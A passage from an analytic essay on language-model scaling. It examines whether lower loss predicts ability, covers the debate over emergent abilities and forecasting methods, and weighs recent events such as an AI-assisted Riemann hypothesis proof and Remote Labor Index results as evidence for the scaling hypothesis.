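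The result is impressive, but it covers only small models and links across a few tens of tokens. The group had to estimate γ with trained language models, because counting every possible context would take far too much text. Several kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Even so, the theory explains only a loss curve. It doesn't predict which abilities a model will gain or when a general method will overtake a specialised one.

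Beren's account predicts that built-in knowledge keeps its advantage only where it fits the data very well. He uses this to explain why convolution has lasted in vision and sound but is rare in language models. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers measured the fit first and then used the result to predict which method would win.

Beren also suggests a way to link the structure of the data to ability. He supposes that advanced mathematics begins to appear at around the millionth most common pattern in ordinary web text. If developers changed the data so that the mathematics began at around the 100,000th or the 10,000th, a model should reach the same mathematics score with 10 to 100 times fewer resources. These figures are only a sketch. If such predictions were made before training and proved correct for several skills, they would be good evidence that one process drives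 both loss and ability.

Such an experiment still wouldn't show whether enlarging a model is enough for it to learn skills that are very rare in ordinary data. Beren says developers no longer rely on enlarging models for this, and instead pay people to demonstrate those skills or have models practise them. If a model learns a skill this way, that doesn't show that a larger model would have learned it from web text alone.

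## Does lower loss mean more ability?

Inferring the scaling hypothesis from a scaling law requires the premise that a model with a lower loss can do more. A scaling law alone doesn't show that this is true, because some very simple learners have scaling laws too.

### A scaling law for coin tosses

Imagine a program whose only job is to predict a biased coin. It watches N tosses and uses the share of heads, q, as its probability of heads on the next toss. If the true probability is p, its expected loss on that toss is

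L = −p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q equals p, and the loss at that point is the irreducible loss. Near its lowest point a smooth curve looks like a parabola, so the excess above the floor grows with the square of the error:

excess ≈ (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

The average squared error of a share estimated from N tosses is p(1 − p)/N, a standard result in statistics. Putting this into the formula cancels p(1 − p) and leaves

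expected excess ≈ 1/(2N)

For a fair coin, whose floor is 0.693 nats, the formula gives these values:

| Tosses | Typical error in q | Expected excess loss (nats) | Logarithm of tosses (base 10) | Logarithm of excess (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 4 | −4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 | 6 | −6.3 |

On logarithmic axes, the excess is a straight line with a slope of −1. (One small repair is necessary. A program that has seen only heads gives tails a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite if tails comes up. Starting the count with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail prevents this and makes little difference once N is large.)

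A researcher could fit this line to short runs and extend it a hundredfold, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and the forecast would be right on average. But after a million tosses, the program has only a slightly more accurate estimate of one number, and it has nothing else to learn.

Cho (2020), in *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli*, used the same example in reply to the paper by Henighan and colleagues. He calculated that a few extra tosses, Δ, would lower the loss by an amount proportional to Δ/N. The expected gain is actually about Δ/(2N²), as the 1/(2N) curve implies, because his formula has another factor that he treated as roughly constant but that on average also shrinks as N grows. Cho had warned that he was "about 99.9% sure" the derivation contained a mistake, and this one doesn't affect his main point. Diminishing returns appear here without a neural network or any language, so he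 suspected that scaling laws owe more to how researchers measure loss than to networks, text or images.

His "strict answer" was that a network compresses its examples as well as counting them. His argument about model size needed an extra assumption about how efficiently networks use their parameters, and he had no explanation for the effect of compute. The coin's exponent is 1 and those measured for language are far smaller, so a language model is evidently learning something more complicated than one probability. But the line would be straight in either case, so only tests of ability can show what the model has learned.

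### From the average to the answer

There is an exact relation between loss and success on a single question. If ℓ is a model's total loss on the tokens of the correct answer, the model's probability of producing that answer is

P = e^(−ℓ)

A lower loss on the answer always means the model has a better chance of giving it. A loss of 2.3 nats means a 10% chance, 0.7 nats a 50% chance, and 0.1 nats a 90% chance.

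Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, start from this formula and explain why it doesn't settle whether lower loss means more ability. Pretraining loss is an average over all the text, so it can fall while the loss on a particular question stays the same. And if the training text contains nothing like the question, the model has to generalise, and how well it does so may depend on more than its training loss. The argument that a near-perfect predictor must be able to reason applies to models with nearly the lowest possible loss, so for models that people can train, researchers have to measure how average loss relates to the answers.

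### Models with equal loss

Du and colleagues tested whether models with the same loss perform equally well, even if they reached that loss in different ways. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension, school and professional exams, and mathematics word problems. A small model late in its training can have the same loss as a large one early on. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. They then trained 28 smaller models from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, and these also largely fell on common curves.

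The correlation between loss and score was −0.99 on a trivia test and a weaker −0.87 on the mathematics problems. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect straight line. Published figures for Meta's LLaMA models showed a similar relationship, except that early in training the largest did worse than smaller models with the same loss.

This is good evidence that, for these tasks, it doesn't matter whether a developer lowers the loss with more parameters or more text. However, all of the group's own models used the same corpus, tokeniser and architecture.

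Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models from many developers, with different designs and training data. The title refers to compression because any program that predicts text can also compress it, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. Loss in bits is the average length of those codes. The group measured each model's loss in bits per character on recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen, and compared it with scores on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The correlation between loss and scores was about −0.95 in each of three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics.

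Huang's group compared coding scores with compression of code (mostly Python), and mathematics scores with compression of mathematics papers. A developer's overall pretraining loss is less specific to each skill. The group also left out models too weak to have acquired these abilities, because such models' scores are mostly noise.

A later test on code found a different curve. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, first repeated the comparison with newer coding models and found no clear correlation. The scores understated some models' ability, because those models left answers blank or in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. To fix the format, the group trained every model further on fewer than 5,000 examples, after which one model's empty answers on a single benchmark fell from 136 to one. They also added more programming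 languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code.

The correlation appeared again, at −0.96, but this time the logarithm of the score was linear in bits per character. Each equal cut in bits per character therefore multiplied the score by the same factor. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%. Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after trying both the score and its logarithm, so the exact shape of the relationship is less certain than the correlation.

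Even a correlation of −0.95 between loss and scores across public models might not mean that lower loss causes higher scores. Developers with more compute and better data may lower the loss and raise the scores in partly separate ways. A better test compares models of the same size and amount of training whose losses differ for some other reason.

### When equal loss gives different scores

Several groups made such comparisons in 2026. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested ways of varying a limited stock of training text. All seven models trained on varied text had lower losses and higher average scores over five benchmarks than the model trained on unvaried text. But the rankings by loss and by score didn't match exactly, and the models were tiny, with 150 million parameters. Five of the ten benchmarks originally chosen didn't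 distinguish between the models.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models in five groups. Models in the same group had the same design, size and ratio of tokens to parameters, and differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Models with lower loss tended to do better after further training on tasks, but in three of the five groups, some did worse than models with higher loss.

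The shape of the network can matter too. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide network with 64 layers and a narrow one with 256, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide network had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. *Nexus* (2026) describes a training method meant to improve benchmark scores while leaving the pretraining loss almost unchanged. Its developers also tracked the loss on a separate collection of text, and that loss did follow benchmark scores closely.

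This is consistent with the results of Du and colleagues, who changed only the size of the model and the amount of text. If a team enlarges a model and keeps the rest of the training setup the same, a lower loss suggests that the model is more able. But if the loss fell because the team changed the network's shape or a training setting, the team has to check the model's task scores to see whether it improved.

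Post-training further weakens the link between loss and ability. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Arkil Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared that ranking with their results on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models came from six families and had gone through six kinds of post-training, which probably explains much of the difference from Huang's result. Huang's group deliberately used models straight from pretraining, arguing that a model tuned to answer questions is no longer a general-purpose predictor of text.

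Patel and colleagues did much better by running each model on worked solutions to problems instead of web text. At every token, they recorded measures such as the model's uncertainty and whether the next token was among its top five predictions. They gave more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model was uncertain. A combination of these measures produced a ranking of the models that had a correlation of 0.81 with their ranking on held-out benchmarks. The models' token probabilities evidently contain a lot of information about ability, and averaging them over web text discards most of it.

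### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Averages over many benchmarks also hide the results on each one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of various sizes on several bodies of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues plotted each task's score against held-out loss and sorted the plots into six types.

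| Type | What happens as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | The score improves along a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss |
| Inverse | The score gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction |
| Noisy | The score improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | The score shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | The score stays low and then climbs steeply |

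Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. The other 28 fell into the remaining five types.

The 39% figure is imprecise because the group sorted the plots by how closely they followed a line, without a numerical cut-off. Someone else might count 15 or 22. Loss and ability can also be related on "unpredictable" tasks. Performance on a breakthrough task, for example, can depend strongly on loss and still be impossible to forecast from small models. Many of the tasks were also too hard for the models tested, and when all the models are guessing, the plot will show no trend, regardless of how larger models would perform.

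More troubling, the curves changed with the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, both sets of models followed the same curve when the group measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed far better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which models looked better.

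A likely reason is that RedPajama includes code. Models trained on it predict code better but don't necessarily understand conversations any better, so their scores look low for their code loss. The claim that lower loss means higher scores is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which text the loss is measured on.

Results also depended on how the models were tested. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another project, which used some of the same training collections but a different architecture and different question formats. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in Gadre's study, which offered fewer answer choices, but improved steadily in the other project. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the other project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The software used in Gadre's study marked wrong answers as correct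 on one of the ten tasks, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out.

### Predicting scores without the loss

A group at Apple got far better results by dropping the loss from the calculation. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions a model gets right, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose a model gets 4% right and α is such that the left side halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The next four models, each with ten times the compute of the last, would get about 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%. The gains grow at first and then shrink, which gives the S-shape seen on many benchmarks.

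The group ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by an average of about 2 percentage points across 12 benchmarks.

They also tried predicting accuracy indirectly, using compute to predict the loss on the correct answers and then using that loss to predict accuracy. Each step fitted the existing data well, but the second step amplified small errors from the first, and the predictions were roughly three times as far off as those of the direct formula. This complicates the argument about scaling, because some abilities do improve predictably with compute, but the more reliable forecasts here didn't use the loss.

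Apple's setup helps explain why all 12 of its benchmarks were fairly predictable when only 18 of Gadre's 46 tasks were. Apple's group made these predictions with one recipe and one mixture of data. The 12 benchmarks were popular ones on which models of this size make progress, and the group fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They say their forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. When they trained on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance however much compute they used.

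In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues, including Lourie and Cho, trained a small neural network to forecast how a language model's scores would develop, instead of fitting a formula. They used 9,504 score histories, covering 66 tasks in each of 144 training runs. For a new run, the forecasting network takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

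Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method, an S-curve that converts average loss into accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave the S-curve the true loss at each later point, which a real forecaster wouldn't know, so its error came entirely from converting loss into accuracy.

To see what the loss contributed, they also trained one version of the network with only the average token probability and another with no probability information. The version with no probabilities did better than the version with the average on eight of ten well-known benchmarks. On HellaSwag, for example, its error was 0.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the version with the average and 0.5 for the full network. A model's earlier scores were more useful for the forecast than its average token probability, and the separate token probabilities improved the forecast further. This agrees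 with what Patel and colleagues found by a different method.

The network can't make predictions until a fifth of the training run is complete, so developers can't use it to decide whether to start a run. It extrapolates by a factor of five at most, compared with a hundred for the loss forecast that GPT-3's results confirmed.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The breakthrough curves have caused the longest argument. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They wrote that such an ability "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models." This gives supporters of the scaling hypothesis a reason to expect new abilities from larger models, but no way to predict which ones.

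Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness comes from how researchers score models. According to Du and colleagues, they blamed nonlinear or discontinuous measures. For example, suppose an answer has ten tokens, all ten must be right, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of getting all ten right |
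|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes two thirds of the loss, but the model still fails nearly nine times out of ten. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.1 nats per token, but the model goes from failing most of the time to succeeding nine times in ten. A graph of the last column shows ability improving late and fast, while the other columns show steady progress in the same model.

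The effect is stronger for longer tasks. The Interconnects newsletter post *How scaling changes model behavior* compares a language model to a chip factory, where a wafer has to survive hundreds or thousands of steps. If there are 1,000 steps and each is 99.9% reliable, 36.8% of wafers survive, but if each is 99.99% reliable, about 90% do. On this view, many abilities that seem new are old ones that have become reliable enough to use.

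The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which a reader questions in a comment below the post. Perhaps one step in a hundred needs a skill that the model lacks. The model will then keep failing at those steps until it learns the skill, however reliable it becomes at the others.

Du and colleagues tested Schaeffer's explanation. Performance on eight of their 12 sets of tasks improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and improved from there. One of the exam sets, MMLU, has four options per question, and models above that loss got about 25% right. The group then rescored the exams with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The threshold stayed at the same loss, though it should have disappeared if it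 had come from counting answers as simply right or wrong.

They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. It had begun to improve before the threshold, but that doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, and it would improve to 0.75 just by giving each option 25%.

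The same problem may explain some evidence on the other side. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one model in an open family built for scaling research, reports that in smaller models accuracy stays near chance "even when the underlying probabilities are improving smoothly." In multiple-choice tests, these are the probabilities of the answer options. As a model gets better at predicting text in general, it will assign higher probabilities to all the options, including the wrong ones, so part of the smooth improvement may not come from knowing the answer. A smoothly widening gap between the probabilities of right and wrong options would be more convincing.

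Schaeffer's explanation is surely correct for tasks that need many correct steps, because the arithmetic is unavoidable there, but it doesn't cover every task. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which some breakthroughs remained after a change of measure. Du's four sets of tasks shared a threshold even though they had different answer formats and came in two languages. A reading test with a format much like MMLU's had no threshold, so the format alone can't be the cause. Du and colleagues think the difference is due to how hard the tasks are. But their figure of 2.2 applies only to their own text and tokeniser, and they found it after training the models.

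The dispute matters less to a user than to a forecaster. Someone who needs a correct ten-token answer doesn't benefit from a model that usually gets eight of the tokens right. But if a smoother measure improves steadily beforehand, a forecaster can anticipate the ability.

### Forecasts made before the run

Krajewski and colleagues recount that in 2023 OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models, trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is a smoother measure than the share of problems solved. The overall trend was regular, but larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on individual problems, so the forecast of the average didn't show how well GPT-4 would do on a given problem.

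Marin went further in 2026 by registering a forecast in advance. Its researchers predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens to within 0.2%, using runs that took 300 times less compute in total. They also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and a set of mathematics problems by predicting the probabilities and then converting them into accuracy with a curve fitted to other developers' models. The description gives no comparable error figure for the score forecasts.

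On the evidence so far, lower loss tends to mean more ability. When developers enlarge a model and keep the recipe fixed, a lower pretraining loss usually comes with higher scores, and for some benchmarks the relation is close enough to use in planning. Researchers have to establish the form of the relation for each task, and it may not hold if the data, architecture or post-training changes. This tendency is enough to expect the next model to be better overall, but a forecaster who predicts a specific ability that no current model has needs evidence about that ability.

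The most useful new evidence would be predictions of named abilities published before a large run begins, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin asked for. A good forecast would give a score and a range for each task. Hu and colleagues already check their ranges against results, and those meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. A good forecast would also limit the computation the model may use per answer, because a rising score could otherwise reflect a bigger search rather than more insight. Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that where a program can check answers automatically, an unlimited search will eventually find a correct one without any learning.

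Above all, the list should include tasks on which the smaller models still score no better than chance. Krajewski and colleagues left such runs out of their fits because the scores were too noisy, which was sensible for their purpose. But the scaling hypothesis is largely about abilities that small models lack, so a forecasting method that works only once an ability has begun to appear can't test the hypothesis.

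## What recent successes and slowdowns are evidence for

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim Bernhard Riemann made in 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, mathematicians can estimate very accurately how many prime numbers are below a given size. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had found a new partial result. Scientific American reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

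Many people cite results like this as evidence that scaling works, and many cited disappointing models in 2024 and 2025 as evidence that it had stopped working. Most of these results are evidence for or against only one or two of the three claims about scale, and usually only with a further assumption.

### A problem named in advance

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checking programs accept it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a second checker found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results behind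 the theorems.

Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shows in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the forecasting site Metaculus projected a date in the 2040s as recently as July, and 2035 just before the announcement. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The Millennium problems are a set of famous prize problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

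The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued for taking the proof seriously because people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before any model could attempt it. This is a better reason than surprise. After earlier successes, by contrast, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. When OpenAI released 706 results at once in October, for example, nobody outside the company could easily tell how many problems its models had tried and failed to solve.

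Rushing and Gomez-Lavin had asked advocates of scaling to predict a larger model's abilities before the model existed. The Riemann hypothesis only partly meets that request, because the task was on record but nobody had said how large a model would need to be to solve it.

The proof doesn't test a scaling law, because no loss formula gives the probability that a model will prove a theorem. It supports the scaling hypothesis only if two further assumptions hold. One is that the ability to prove theorems carries over to other work. Williams suggests that it may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", which includes many kinds of work but not all.

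The other assumption is that scale made the difference. Claude's abilities come from pretraining and reinforcement learning, it uses computation to work through each problem, and in this case it also had expert help. In the letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge says that he was combining two ideas from a simplified setting and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Between the failure reported in August and the success in November, the model, the computation, the published mathematics and the human guidance may all have changed. To isolate scale, someone would have to give the same help and computation to a smaller model trained with the same recipe, and see whether it failed.

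### From 6 freelance projects to 99

The Riemann proof is little evidence either way on whether current methods are leading to general ability or to extraordinary skill only where a program can check the answer. Both views predict that AI will eventually prove hard theorems.

A better test would use work that only people can judge. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, across 23 kinds of work, including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and trained reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

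The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, or about 6 of them. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had completed 16.1%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, or about 99 projects. Such a rise is hard to explain by skill at mathematics and programming alone, because the projects include so much visual and design work. I think this is stronger evidence of general ability than the Riemann proof.

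It still doesn't cover the full range of cognitive work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with people. They also excluded work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions would leave out Williams's wedding planner, who has to negotiate with caterers and calm the couple's parents, and much of what managers, teachers and nurses do.

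The index also doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the agents' working conditions changed along with the models. The Decoder reports that for the July results, the team gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision. *AI打工大排行*, from the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), adds that the spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, and $50 for the other models. It also reports the Center for AI Safety's view that extra spending led to better work because of the reviewing agent.

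Some of the improvement must have come from the models themselves. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, which completed 8.3% with the same kind of reviewing agent. American export controls interrupted the Fable 5 test after 218 projects, but even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. However, better data or more reinforcement learning could produce the same gap without a larger model.

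The July results also complicate forecasts based on how long a task takes a person. Longer programming tasks tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold on the index. Forecasters therefore can't assume that agents will progress from two-hour projects to twenty-hour ones.

### High scores and unreliable answers

A high score on a benchmark doesn't show how reliable a model is. A model that answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try could score lower on a stricter test that counts a question only if the model gets it right five times out of five.

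Suppose a model scores 97% on a test when it gets one try at each question, and the test is then changed to count a question only if the model answers it correctly on all five tries. If the model always fails the same 3% of questions, its score stays at 97%. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of error on every try, its score falls to about 86%. In the second case the model can answer every question but sometimes doesn't, which matters in a long job where one wrong step spoils the result.

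Models also fall short on real work tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, the two leading models scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

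These results are evidence against the view that current models already have general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence about the scaling hypothesis, which is about larger models and doesn't include a date. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if reliability stopped improving for several generations of models while single-try scores approached 100%, because most jobs require reliability.

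### Three meanings of "scaling has stopped"

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, most of the industry expected further scaling to keep working. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in December 2024 that this belief had held until about a month earlier, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg each reported trouble. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

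People then began to say that scaling had "hit a wall", which could mean at least three things:

- The loss of new models is higher than the fitted curve predicts.
- Scores on tasks have stopped rising.
- Users don't find the new models much better.

Only the first would contradict a scaling law, and the 2024 reports gave no loss figures. The large laboratories rarely publish the losses of their leading models, so outsiders can't check them against a curve. Marin's forecast, the best recent public test, was accurate, but it was for a far smaller model than the ones in the reports.

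Statements from the laboratories are weaker evidence. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, wrote in November 2025 that better pretraining had contributed to a very large jump and that there were "no walls in sight". Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining was still giving Anthropic gains. Both have an interest in saying so, and neither gave a figure for the model's loss, so a "gain" could mean a lower loss or a higher test score. I take these statements as modest evidence that larger or better pretraining runs are still worth the money. That is a weaker claim than saying that loss is still falling as the scaling laws predict.

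Scores kept rising too, though partly for other reasons. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By the company's own figures, it answered about 62% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, the model most people were using. On a mathematics competition it scored 37%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason with reinforcement learning, scored 87% on the same competition. Pretraining at a larger scale had helped, but training models to reason was now a much better use of money for mathematics.

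The third meaning has the strongest evidence. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, estimated that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. He posted five pairs of unlabelled answers from the two models and asked his followers to vote. They preferred GPT-4's answer in four of the five pairs.

That was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it was compatible with the scaling law. OpenAI's old formula predicts that ten times the compute will cut the loss by about 10%, but it doesn't predict how many people will notice. Users also tend to ask for things that models can already do. If the old model handles 95% of someone's requests well, even a perfect new one can improve only the other 5%. A mathematician or an engineer with a much harder problem might see a large difference between the same two models.

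GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, also disappointed many users, partly because they had waited so long for it. But Epoch AI estimated that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, people who cited GPT-5 as evidence that scaling up no longer worked were citing a model that OpenAI hadn't scaled up. The disappointment was mostly evidence about users' expectations and OpenAI's choice to put more of its effort into reinforcement learning.

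### Running out of text

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever said that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end". He compared data to a fossil fuel, arguing that computation was still growing but there was only one internet, and developers had used most of it.

The scaling laws themselves predict that progress will slow if text runs out, so this need not mean that they had failed. The table below applies Hoffmann's formula to further increases in compute, starting from the hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens (700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens of text). In the middle column, the extra compute goes equally into more parameters and more new text. In the last column, there is no more text, so all the extra compute goes into a larger model.

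| Compute | Loss if text keeps growing | Loss if text stays at 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.814 | 1.814 |
| 10 times | 1.778 | 1.793 |
| 100 times | 1.752 | 1.784 |
| No limit | 1.690 | 1.776 |

With the text fixed, even unlimited compute barely beats what a tenfold increase would achieve with new text. A developer in that position would see progress nearly stop, although every loss in the last column follows the formula exactly. (The constants are uncertain, and the formula doesn't cover training on the same text several times, which can help to some extent. Neither point changes the argument.)

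A shortage of text therefore limits what developers can do with the law but is not evidence against it. It would count against the scaling hypothesis if developers had no other useful ways to use compute, but by late 2026 they clearly did. They were training models by reinforcement learning, paying people to demonstrate rare skills, generating new text with existing models, and letting models work longer on each problem. The scores on freelance projects rose sixteenfold in the two years after Sutskever's talk, with most of the rise in 2026.

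Sutskever went further in his November 2025 interview with Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He agreed that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but doubted that it would transform everything. This challenges Branwen's version of the scaling hypothesis, in which enlarging one general design is enough. Sutskever's view carries more weight because he did as much as anyone to promote scaling, but he isn't a neutral judge, since he now runs a company that is betting on new research ideas.

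The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the rise on the Remote Labor Index don't refute his prediction that progress would need new ideas as well as big computers, because both came from systems that combined larger budgets with newer training methods. Someone who thinks scale was enough would have to show that the newer methods were minor additions. Amodei believes roughly this, since he treats reinforcement learning as one more thing to scale.

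### Which claims the events bear on

In the table, "for" and "against" describe the direction of the evidence, followed by the assumption it needs.

| Event | Scaling laws | Scaling hypothesis | Bitter lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | No bearing | For, if skill at proofs carries over to other work and scale was the main cause | Weakly for, if computation mattered more than Alpöge's guidance |
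| Remote Labor Index, 2.5% to 41.3% | No bearing | For, if scale mattered more than tools and the reviewing agent | Weakly for, if the gains came from general methods |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks, 65% for the two leading models | No bearing | Against only if larger models fail to do better | No bearing |
| Lukewarm reactions to GPT-4.5 | No bearing without a loss figure | Weakly against, if ten times the compute should have been obvious to users | No bearing |
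| Lukewarm reactions to GPT-5 | No bearing | Almost none, because it probably used less training compute | No bearing |
| Shortage of new text | Consistent with the laws | Against, if developers have no other good use for compute | Depends on whether learning from human text is a general method |

The first column is nearly empty because none of these events involved a measurement of loss. The evidence in the last column is weak throughout because Sutton's claim compares general methods with specialised ones over decades, and none of these events included a specialised rival with a similar budget. The comparison would have been much more informative if a team had spent the same money on a hand-built theorem prover, or on separate programs for each kind of freelance work.

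### How the sceptics' case has held up

The best-known sceptical essay on scaling is *AI scaling myths* (2024), which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Its subtitle is "Scaling will run out. The question is when." They were answering the view that existing trends would continue for many more orders of magnitude and might lead to general intelligence. They thought there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to general intelligence.

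Narayanan and Kapoor gave four main reasons. First, scaling seems predictable because people misunderstand the scaling laws, which predict how well a model guesses the next word. Users care about abilities, for which there is no comparable law. Second, language models may be limited to the kinds of task that appear in their training data, in which case more text stops helping once it adds no new kinds of task. Third, developers were already near the limit of high-quality text, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that text written by models could replace it in bulk. Fourth, the market was pushing developers towards smaller models, which cost less to run.

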